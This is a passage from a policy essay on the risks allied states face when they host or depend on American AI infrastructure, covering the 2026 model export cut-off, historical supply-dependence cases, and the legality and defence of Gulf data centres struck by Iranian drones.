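Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said such letters need no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department was recruiting allies into Pax Silica that month, but it had no formal say in whether to cut them off.

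Nobody in Washington seems to have been trying to extract anything from Europe or Japan. The allies were bystanders in a dispute between an American company and its government. Such a cut-off is uncomfortable for a host in a different way from blackmail, because the host can't avoid it by making concessions to the supplier.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also leads to more refusals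 of harmless requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

Foreign governments gained no assurance from the settlement. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the two sides for settling through private letters and publishing no standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

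### What allied governments did next

Most hosts moved closer to Washington. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission raised the question of access with the White House and sent a delegation to prepare a regular dialogue on models, chips and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

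Requests for access brought slow results. *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026) reports that on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access to Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), published days before NATO's July summit in Ankara, described access as a dispute for informal talks at the summit.

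Some governments also tried to depend a little less on American companies. France cited the June order when it announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic firm, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. Companies moved faster, and some signed backup contracts with non-American firms that offer models with downloadable weights.

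Several projects that look like responses to the cut-off began before it. The Canadian AI company Cohere and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha announced a partnership in April, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026). On 3 June the Commission adopted its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That proposal and a new chips law, which aims for €120 billion of investment through 2035, still need 18 to 24 months of negotiation, according to DigiconAsia. The British state invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), but it had set up its Sovereign AI unit in 2025. The June order probably made these plans easier to defend in parliaments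 and budget meetings.

A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American technology, so he has an interest in making this claim, but it fits what governments did in the following months.

### Uranium in 1974 and the gas pipeline in 1982

The United States has previously limited its allies' access to a supply it dominated. In the early 1970s it enriched nearly all the uranium used by power reactors outside the communist countries. In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because reactors already under contract would use the full capacity of its three plants. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional. No ally had done anything to provoke this, and customers who had thought of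 American fuel as a normal purchase learned they might not get any.

Western Europe then built its own enrichment industry, through projects that had begun before the closure. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together in the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, which led to the company Urenco. France had enriched uranium for its weapons since the 1960s, and in 1973 it set up Eurodif, a consortium for civilian fuel, with several partners. Both projects came from commercial ambition and an older wish not to depend on Washington, which had itself tightened its contract terms in 1973. The closure brought them customers, because a utility that wanted fuel for a reactor ordered in late 1974 had few other suppliers to choose from. It's hard to say how much of the capacity would have been built otherwise.

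Brazil changed course more clearly. Its contracts for two planned reactors were among those that became conditional. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel, both of which can also serve a weapons programme. The US government objected strongly. Brazil's military later ran a secret enrichment programme, as did its rival, Argentina. Neither country built a bomb, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's plants, but for over a decade the supply problem had helped make their rivalry more dangerous.

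The pipeline dispute ended differently because the allies had the means to refuse to comply. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms making equipment under American licences, including builders of turbines based on General Electric designs. The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States now uses to restrict chip sales, applies to foreign factories in a similar way.

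European governments told their firms to ignore Reagan's sanctions. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to order its firms to fulfil their contracts. The United States barred those companies from receiving some American goods. In November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc. Gas was reaching Western Europe through the new Soviet pipeline by early 1984.

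In 1982, France could send compressors to the Soviet Union because the equipment was in France. But no European government could have ordered Fable 5 turned back on in June 2026, because the model was running on machines outside its control. A host with chips and downloadable models on its own soil is closer to France's position and can keep operating while diplomats try to settle the dispute.

### When fear of a cut-off leads to conflict

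The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that economic dependence discourages a state from going to war while it expects trade to continue, but encourages war once it expects to be shut out. His cases mostly involve rivals. A host is very unlikely to attack its own supplier, so its fear of being cut off affects the risk of conflict less directly, through the choices it makes to protect itself.

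Suppose a supplier asks a host for help in a dispute, for instance by lending airfields or sending warships. Let C be what joining would cost the host, L what it would lose in a cut-off, and q the chance that the supplier cuts it off for refusing. A calculating host joins if q × L is greater than C. With C at 6 and L at 20, it joins once it thinks the chance of a cut-off exceeds 30 per cent. If a fallback halves L to 10, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If L is only 5, the host stays out even when a cut-off is certain. (The units are invented, and real governments also care about honour and elections.)

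By this measure, the June order posed little danger. Allies lost access to two models for under three weeks, and the next-best Claude model stayed available. L would be much higher for a country whose hospitals, tax offices and air defences all ran on one supplier's cloud.

A host that fears losing its supplier's support may try to prove its loyalty, even without an open threat. During the Vietnam War, Park Chung-hee's government feared that the United States would move its soldiers from South Korea to Vietnam, so it offered troops of its own. More than 300,000 South Koreans served in Vietnam between 1964 and 1973, and about 5,000 died. Park also had other motives, since Washington paid generously and modernised the South Korean army. He got less protection than he hoped for, as President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions from South Korea in 1971.

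A host that behaves this way is more likely to fight in its supplier's wars and gives the supplier's enemies a reason to strike it. The June order suggests that the host may not even get secure access in return, since the allies that had founded Pax Silica with the United States lost access along with everyone else.

**Building at home.** Domestic capacity lowers L, and with it the pressure to join a dispute, but the risk is that the capacity can also be used for other things. Nixon's withdrawal helped prompt Park to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, which might have provoked North Korea. In 1975 his government contracted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976, after Washington, its supplier, threatened to end its support.

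Iran's case ended worse. Under the Shah, it bought a share in Eurodif and expected enriched uranium in return. After the 1979 revolution it fell out with France and never received any. Iranian officials have cited this for decades as the reason they must enrich at home. It can't be the whole reason, since Iran hid important parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

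A national chatbot for schools and tax offices will not alarm neighbouring states, but a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws might, because they can't tell from outside whether its owner wants to repair its own networks or break into other people's. Home-grown AI therefore lowers the risk of conflict when a host builds ordinary civilian capacity but could raise it if several rivals rush to build cyber-capable models because they no longer trust a shared supplier.

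**Hedging.** Buying from both rival suppliers, as Kazakhstan does by belonging to both blocs, also lowers L and costs much less than building. It leaves a host freer to stay out of a war. In the Gulf, Oman had good relations with both sides and suffered far fewer attacks than its neighbours. But each supplier has less reason to help a partner it only half trusts, and may demand that the host choose between them, as the State Department planned to do in its draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Hedging is safest in peacetime, because hosts that wait until a crisis are likely to anger one side just when they need its help.

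Sometimes the fear of a cut-off prevents fighting. Pakistan was an American ally with mostly American weapons when it went to war with India in 1965. Washington stopped arms deliveries to both countries in September, and within weeks they accepted a ceasefire. Pakistan had the stronger reason to stop, because it depended far more on American arms and was running short of ammunition. If a host attacked a neighbour, its supplier could similarly suspend the cloud services the host's army relied on. This would probably work only once. Pakistan turned to China for weapons after 1965, and American pressure had less effect on it afterwards.

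### Mutual and one-sided dependence

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues for mutual dependence, in which the supplier also needs something from its partners. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, warns about one-sided dependence. The two positions are compatible. Their practical difference is whether a partner can move from one-sided to mutual dependence, and few can.

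Mutual dependence protects a partner by increasing what the supplier would lose from a cut-off. If refusing service would lose the supplier only 1 in sales, its threat is easy to believe. If the partner can retaliate by withholding something worth 8, the supplier would lose 9, and it would carry out the threat only over something important. The best evidence comes from two rivals, the United States and China. In April 2025 the United States required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, and by the end of the month the two governments had suspended most of these measures for a year. China had leverage because American industry could not quickly replace its refined minerals. The Netherlands has comparable leverage through ASML, Taiwan through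 TSMC and South Korea through its memory chips.

Most hosts are easy for a supplier to replace. Kenya or El Salvador can offer land, electricity and a market, but so can dozens of other countries. Christoph argues that governments should judge every sovereign AI project by how much bargaining power it gives them, and he notes that hosts often give away the value of scarce land and electricity in tax holidays. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is more relevant to these hosts, and pooling purchases with neighbours is a more realistic remedy for them than trying to become indispensable.

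Mutual dependence has its own danger, because two governments that can hurt each other can also misjudge each other. The exchange over rare earths might have kept escalating. One-sided dependence looks calmer because the weaker side gives in, but it also carries a risk of conflict, since a host that always gives in will do so when its supplier asks for help in a war.

### What would make a supply guarantee credible

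Nuclear fuel has the longest record of attempts to guarantee supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A state that loses its supply and can't replace it on the market may buy from the reserve if it is complying with its inspection agreement. The reserve is outside the big suppliers' territory, and the seller who cut the state off can't veto the purchase. The United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium in a 2009 agreement with Washington, then bought fuel from several companies in different countries so that no single seller could stop its reactors.

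AI models are harder to hold in reserve than reactor fuel, because fuel gets used up, while a government with a copy of a model's weights can run it indefinitely and copy it again. No American administration would store a frontier model abroad to protect partners against the orders it uses to control such models. But a supplier could leave an encrypted copy of the previous generation with a neutral third party, with chips reserved to run it, and agree in advance which events would release the key. In a cut-off, a host would lose some quality but keep its services running. Such a guarantee would have held in June 2026, when Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, so it would require little of Washington beyond what it already did then.

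Washington would also need to change how it decides to cut off access. The administration could publish the conditions under which it will withdraw a model, tell affected governments beforehand and give the State Department a vote. Omran Sharaf, the Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, has asked for partners to help set controls rather than have them imposed. A fixed notice period would probably fail in the first serious emergency, because a president who thinks a model is helping someone attack the power grid will not wait thirty days. A promise to provide a substitute could survive such an emergency, because keeping it does not require leaving the dangerous model switched on.

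The simplest guarantee of chip supply is early delivery. A host with two years of spare parts and replacement chips is under less pressure during a licence dispute. Washington would reasonably object that stockpiles are easier to smuggle to China, but it could ask for inspections in return.

Financial stakes can make a supplier's promise of access credible if the supplier would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The Emirati deal mostly gives the United States leverage over the Emirates instead. The data centres the Emirates are financing in the United States, at least as large as those at home, are property that Washington can seize. The American servers in Abu Dhabi give the Emirates only weak leverage in return.

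The conditions attached to a supply guarantee affect the risk of war as much as its strength does. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers whether a state accepts inspections, not whether it supported another country's military campaign. If Washington guaranteed compute on condition that chips stay out of Chinese hands, a host could comply and still stay out of American wars. If Washington reserved the right to suspend partners that are "insufficiently aligned", every host would have to guess whether alignment required letting American bombers use its airfields.

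## How a hosted data centre becomes a target

Even if a host keeps its access to American technology, an enemy of the United States may bomb its data centre. Iran bombed data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

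### The strikes on Amazon's sites

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two data centres in the Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Shahed is a slow propeller drone that flies to fixed coordinates, explodes on impact and is cheap enough to launch by the hundred. A nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the building or had another target.

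In its first notice, Amazon mentioned only "objects that struck the data center" at about 4:30 p.m. Emirati time, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The company took about 36 hours to confirm drone strikes, The Stack reports. After the explosions, firefighters cut the power, and the water they used ruined more equipment.

Amazon groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more buildings with their own power, cooling and network connections, so the other zones can take over if one fails. All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Standard recovery plans could not cope with losing two zones, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East,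 Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, and customers were responsible for their own backups elsewhere.

An invented example shows why the design works against accidents but not against an enemy. Suppose each of the three zones has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year, independently of the others. The chance that two or more have one in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an enemy attacks the region in a war, and that half of such attacks hit two or more zones. The yearly chance of losing two or more zones to an attack is then 1 per cent, more than thirty times as high.

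According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, several large Emirati banks reported disruptions, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, as did the ride and delivery app Careem and two payment companies. Chan points out that the effects stayed local, whereas earlier AWS software failures had disrupted services around the world.

Bahrain's losses grew over the following weeks. On 23 March Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). The next day journalists in Bahrain could not open the government's online portal, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). AWS had said in 2025 that more than 85 per cent of the Bahraini government's computing work ran in the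 cloud. On 1 April an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecoms company that manages AWS systems in Bahrain, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). That month Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole AWS region went offline. Cruise missiles hit the site again months later.

At the end of April, Amazon still expected to restore its Bahrain and Emirati regions within several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, it gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already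 used backups to move elsewhere. Amazon is replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### Iran's reasons and its list of targets

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Guards said that AWS hosted American military work in Bahrain, a claim Amazon declined to comment on. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), Iran also alleged that the American military used the data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

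Military use was probably only part of the motive. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, judge that Iran very likely hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because a Shahed drone is accurate enough to hit a building that size and Iran's other strikes had been fairly precise. They suggest that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt ordinary life, and perhaps learn whether losing the sites hampered its enemies' armed forces. Bombing a Chinese company's data centre would also have frightened investors, but hitting American technology companies put pressure on Trump as well, because they drive much of the growth in the US stock market.

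American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which has ties to the Guards, published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure". CSIS counts 29 targets on it, across Bahrain, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel. The companies named included Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to Euronews (2026), and some of the sites were ordinary offices.

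On 31 March the Guards went further and named eighteen companies whose facilities they would attack, one "for every assassination in Iran", from 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. They called American technology companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" and told their employees to stay away from work. The full list in IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Boeing, Tesla and the Emirati company G42 but not Amazon, although Business Today counts Amazon among the companies warned. G42's inclusion matters for other hosts because it means a local company can become a target by building American AI capacity. The strike on Batelco came within about a day of the threat. Iran separately threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE cluster.

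### Whether the sites did military work

Farsakh claims that Amazon's Gulf cloud was processing targeting data for American operations, but this is hard to confirm. Neither UNIDIR nor Just Security found public information showing that the bombed sites did any military work. If Farsakh is right, the sites were at least arguably lawful targets.

They may be talking about different things. AWS as a company certainly works for the American military. It hosts Maven, the Pentagon system that helps select targets, and shares a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It is also the main cloud provider for Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used during the war. So Amazon's machines very probably handled targeting data somewhere. But AWS has 39 regions, and Farsakh offers no evidence that this work ran in the Emirates or Bahrain.

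American rules make it unlikely that the most sensitive data was there. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States, unless the data is on Pentagon premises or an authorised official permits otherwise. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said classified work stays in American facilities, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. Amazon also has regions reserved for the Pentagon, according to The Intercept.

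Those rules cover storing data, not running AI models. Just Security notes that armed forces like to have computing power close to the fighting so that data takes less time to travel. By that reasoning, if American forces used the sites at all, they were more likely running AI on them than storing files. Israel or the Gulf states' own forces could also have used them. The lack of public evidence proves little either way, since a secret contract would leave none. Farsakh's claim is plausible for AWS as a whole but unproven for the three sites, and Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it was true of them.

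### When an attack on a data centre is lawful

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which a belligerent may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. The standard definition of a military objective is in Article 52(2) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined that treaty, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

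An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether a data centre makes such a contribution normally depends on its current or intended future use. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a military objective, because the particular building has to serve the military.

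Just Security calls the first test fairly easy to meet. Servers that process intelligence or help plan operations pass it, while servers that hold personnel files on civilian park rangers do not. The second test depends more on the circumstances. An attacker needs a concrete gain, not just a vague hope of weakening the enemy. Backups elsewhere reduce the advantage but do not remove it, since the enemy can soon carry on.

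An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule, since no commander is ever certain, but the attacker has to assess the evidence before it fires. If state television described Iran's motive accurately, that is a problem for Iran, because a belligerent may not bomb a building to find out what is inside. In The Intercept's version, Iran wanted to highlight the sites' role, which would at least imply that Iran thought it already knew what that role was.

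An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared to the military advantage. The attacker also has to take feasible precautions, such as choosing a smaller weapon or a cyberattack if either would achieve the same result. Foreseeable deaths in a hospital that lost its patient records would count as harm. Customers losing access to their bank accounts would not, unless the outage led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers still disagree about whether destroying civilian data counts as harm in itself.

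Governments also disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel hold that once the military uses part of a building, the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still count it. The United States presumably had enemy buildings in mind, but its position also reduces the protection of a Gulf bank that shares a data centre with the Pentagon.

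If a data centre in a Gulf city runs banks, a delivery app and hospital records, bombing it is unlawful however much it costs Amazon or the American stock market, because economic harm is not a military advantage. A plan to move military work there next month could change that, but suspicion alone could not.

At a mixed site, one hall schedules fuel and repairs for American aircraft flying against Iran, and the other halls store the same bank and hospital records. This scheduling contributes to military action, and destroying the hall might delay flights. If American forces can switch to another data centre within an hour, Iran would gain very little. On the Red Cross view, the loss of the civilian servers could easily be excessive compared with that gain. On the American view, Iran would not have to count those servers, but it would still have to count harm to the night staff and neighbours,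 and any patient deaths it could foresee.

The last site only runs a model that picks targets for American bombers. Iran could lawfully bomb it, subject to the same limits on harm to staff and neighbours. Whether the site is a lawful target depends on what its machines are doing at the time. If it trained the model a year ago but now trains a chatbot for schools, its past work does not make it a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar quoted by The Intercept, thinks a site still fine-tuning a model for current operations could be a target.

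All three buildings look alike from the air, and cloud companies do not publish which customers run where. If Jarnecki and Sylvia are right that Iran did not know what the Amazon sites were doing, it probably broke its duty to check, even if someone later proves that American forces used them. Just Security reaches no final verdict because too few facts are public. But the law can't reliably protect a host from an attacker willing to act on a suspicion it can't confirm.

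### What hosting adds to the risk

Iran would have attacked the Gulf states even if they had hosted no data centres. It hit ports and airports, and its strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex halted production of liquefied natural gas and pushed European gas prices to a four-year high. On 28 February alone, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, according to Just Security, a day before any drone hit an Amazon site. Reports describe only a handful of incidents that damaged data centres or technology offices. In one, debris from an intercepted missile or drone hit an Oracle building in Dubai, and another damaged a site run by the British company Pure DC.

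Iran also had a limited number of drones and crews. Without Amazon sites in the Emirates, it would probably have sent them at something else, perhaps a fuel depot or a hotel. In a full-scale war, then, hosting may mostly change which buildings the enemy hits. That still matters to residents, because a fire at a data centre, unlike one at a fuel depot, can lock people out of their bank accounts or erase a company's records.

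In a smaller confrontation, hosting could affect whether the enemy attacks at all, because a raid on a data centre is inexpensive and, unlike a strike on an air base, is unlikely to kill dozens of American soldiers. On 31 March the Guards threatened to attack one company facility for each assassination, which tied the scale of their retaliation to the number of killings. Iran was already at war at the time, so the threat is only weak evidence of what a more cautious government would do in peacetime.

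Hosting can also cost the country investment even where no drone hits. Pure DC paused its investments in the region after the damage, according to SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut. OpenAI had not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi more than a year after it announced its cluster, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is unlikely to be the only reason, since the delay began well before it.

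### Pine Gap, Nurrungar and North West Cape

Australia has the longest experience of hosting American technology that an enemy might want to destroy. By the early 1970s it had three important joint facilities. The naval station at North West Cape sent very low frequency radio signals to submerged American submarines, including some that carried nuclear missiles. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, controlled satellites that intercepted Soviet signals, including the data that missiles transmitted during tests. Nurrungar, in the South Australian desert, received warnings from satellites that could detect the heat of a missile launch.

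Desmond Ball, a strategist at the Australian National University, argued in his 1980 book *A Suitable Piece of Real Estate* that these facilities made Australia a nuclear target. In a nuclear war, the Soviet Union would have wanted to cut the Americans off from their submarines and warning satellites. It would have had little other reason to use warheads on the Australian desert. Ball also objected that successive governments had told Australians too little about the facilities for them to judge the risk.

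The government's fullest reply came from Prime Minister Bob Hawke, who described the facilities' general purposes to parliament in 1984. He argued that they made nuclear war less likely. Early warning meant neither superpower could count on a successful surprise attack, and Pine Gap helped the United States check whether Moscow was keeping its arms control agreements. Washington would hardly have signed them without a way to check compliance. Ball came to accept that argument for Pine Gap but remained more critical of the other two facilities. Kim Beazley, Hawke's defence minister, later said the government had thought the facilities probably were targets and had accepted the risk for the sake of global stability.

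Ball and Hawke could both be right, because Ball was talking about what would happen to Australia in a nuclear war, and Hawke about how likely such a war was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the facilities there is a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war and a 10 per cent chance that such a war includes a strike on Australia. Australia's yearly risk of being struck is then 0.1 per cent. If the facilities raise the chance of a strike in a war to 80 per cent, they have to cut the yearly chance of war to 0.125 per cent to leave Australia's risk unchanged. That would be a large effect for two satellite stations and a radio transmitter. But Australians would also have suffered from a nuclear war in which Australia was not struck, so even a much smaller reduction might have been worth the added risk of a strike.

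Australia had little control over how the United States used North West Cape. In October 1973 Washington declared a worldwide alert without first asking Britain, and used the station to pass on the order without telling Gough Whitlam's government. The station could have become a target in a crisis that Australian ministers did not know they were part of. In January 1974 the United States and Australia agreed to run it jointly, with an Australian deputy commander. Later Australian governments insisted that the facilities operate with Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence". Australians learned more about what the stations did, but the stations remained just as attractive to Soviet planners as targets.

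Nobody attacked the three facilities, but that is weak evidence that they were safe, because the superpowers never fought each other directly. The comparison with data centres also has limits. A Soviet strike on Pine Gap would have been part of a nuclear war, while Iran could hit an Amazon data centre with a drone that costs less than many cars. The Soviet Union also knew a good deal about Pine Gap, because an employee of the American company that built its satellites sold their secrets to Moscow in the mid-1970s. Iran probably had only suspicions about Amazon. Finally, a commercial data centre gives its host no benefit like early warning or arms control to offset the danger.

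Australia had an advantage over Gulf hosts in that the land around the facilities was mostly desert, though Alice Springs is less than 20 kilometres from Pine Gap. Cloud companies build near cities because their customers and power lines are there.

### What would make a site less worth attacking

Just Security describes several ways to keep military work away from civilian data. Armed forces can use their own data centres, as South Korea does for its sensitive defence documents, or rent separate buildings or portable units from a cloud company. Failing that, they can at least avoid buildings that host systems for banks and hospitals. Separation by software alone would help much less, because military and civilian work would still share the same machines and a strike would hit both.

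Completely separating military from civilian computing may be impossible. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, warn that when a government buys ordinary commercial services, the company often can't separate the government's work from other customers'. Israel argues that its own data centres cannot match the big cloud companies' advanced chips and storage. Gulf hosts could still require that foreign military work stay off sites that run essential civilian services. Distance would be a weak reason to refuse. A request and its reply need at least a ninth of a second to travel by optical fibre between Abu Dhabi and northern Virginia, which are roughly 11,300 kilometres apart. That's too slow for steering a drone around a building, but it matters little for planning the next day's air strikes. The risk of cut cables is a better reason to keep computing nearby, because some of the Gulf's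 undersea links pass through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

Putting military and civilian computing at separate sites would make an attack on the civilian site harder to justify and an attack on the military site easier. Separation would work better if the company said publicly that a site was civilian, as Hickey and colleagues recommend, and let a neutral inspector confirm it. An enemy that wanted to avoid killing civilians might then leave the site alone, but one that wanted to hurt American companies and frighten investors would still have the same reason to bomb it.

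**Hardening the site.** The Emirates are considering underground data centres. Rock would protect the chips and stored data, the parts that Amazon could not recover, but would do less to keep the service running. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt site underground would still have to release about 200 megawatts through cooling equipment at the surface, and it would need power from outside. A few drones could shut it down by hitting that equipment. Cooling units and transformers can be replaced, though it might take months, whereas lost data cannot be recovered. Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* proposes better fire suppression and protected cable routes alongside hardened power and cooling. Fire suppression is probably among the cheaper improvements after the water damage in March.

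**Air defence.** Defending a site against large numbers of cheap drones is difficult. If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent in an attack by ten drones and 79 per cent in an attack by thirty. Estimates of a Shahed's price range from about $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones cost less, and a site with its own short-range defences would at least force the attacker to use more drones. Debris from a successful interception can still do damage, as it did to the Oracle building. Gulf states also have to decide whether the next battery should protect a server hall or a desalination plant that people depend on for drinking water.

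Copying data abroad helped most in March. Most AWS customers were running again elsewhere while the buildings were still damaged, and those who lost data permanently had kept it only at the affected sites. Atalan suggests that Gulf states store backups for one another. That would help if an enemy attacked only one of them, but Iran fired on all six in the spring. Copies in India, Singapore or Europe would be safer. Within a couple of weeks, some Gulf customers had already asked Indian companies about up to 500 megawatts of capacity.

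Sending copies abroad may conflict with laws that require banks and ministries to keep data at home. Estonia got around a similar problem by keeping copies of its government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that remains under Estonian control. A Gulf government could make the same arrangement with a country outside Iranian drone range.

An enemy also gains less by bombing a bank's servers if backups let the bank reopen in another country within an hour. The legal effect of backups is mixed. Good civilian backups reduce the expected harm to civilians, which makes a strike on a site with both civilian and military uses easier to defend as proportionate. If the site's military work is also backed up, the strike is harder to defend because it brings less military advantage.

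Spare capacity is much harder to arrange for AI than for ordinary records. A bank's data fits on a modest number of disks, and a second copy costs little. A large AI cluster needs thousands of scarce chips and a power station's worth of electricity, and no company keeps a second one idle in case the first is destroyed. If an enemy destroyed a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, its customers would have to compete for chips already in use elsewhere. The Gulf's AI campuses are therefore likely to remain more tempting targets than its ordinary cloud sites, however well their owners back up the data. Moving military work to another country could also put that country at risk, and UNIDIR warns that a belligerent might then strike data centres in neutral states.

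## How an attack on one host spreads to other states

After the March strikes, Amazon told its Gulf customers to move their work to data centres in Europe, the United States or Asia. An army that rents space on the same cloud can move its work just as easily. Its enemy then has a reason to look for the new site, which may be in a country outside the war.

### Military work in neutral countries

UNIDIR argues that armed forces' growing reliance on commercial clouds could lead a belligerent to attack states far from the fighting. Cloud companies spread work across many countries, so the machines running one side's targeting software may be on neutral soil. The other side might see no way to stop the software except by bombing those machines.

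Something close to this had already happened when UNIDIR presented it as a theoretical danger. In March, Iran bombed the Amazon sites in the Emirates, which were not fighting Iran. Iran would probably argue that a state that hosts American forces isn't neutral.

Bombing a neutral country would be a much bigger step. The attacker would have to find out where the work had gone and decide that interrupting it was worth making a new enemy, even though the work could move again the same day. Iranian missiles with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach Mumbai, for instance, but striking a data centre there would disrupt the work for only a few hours and bring Iran into conflict with a nuclear-armed state. The danger is greater for a weak neutral country close to the fighting.

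In the 1960s, Cambodia was neutral in the Vietnam War, but North Vietnamese forces kept bases and supply routes just inside its border. The United States began bombing them secretly in March 1969 and sent in ground troops a year later. American planners could roughly locate the bases and had little to fear from Cambodia.

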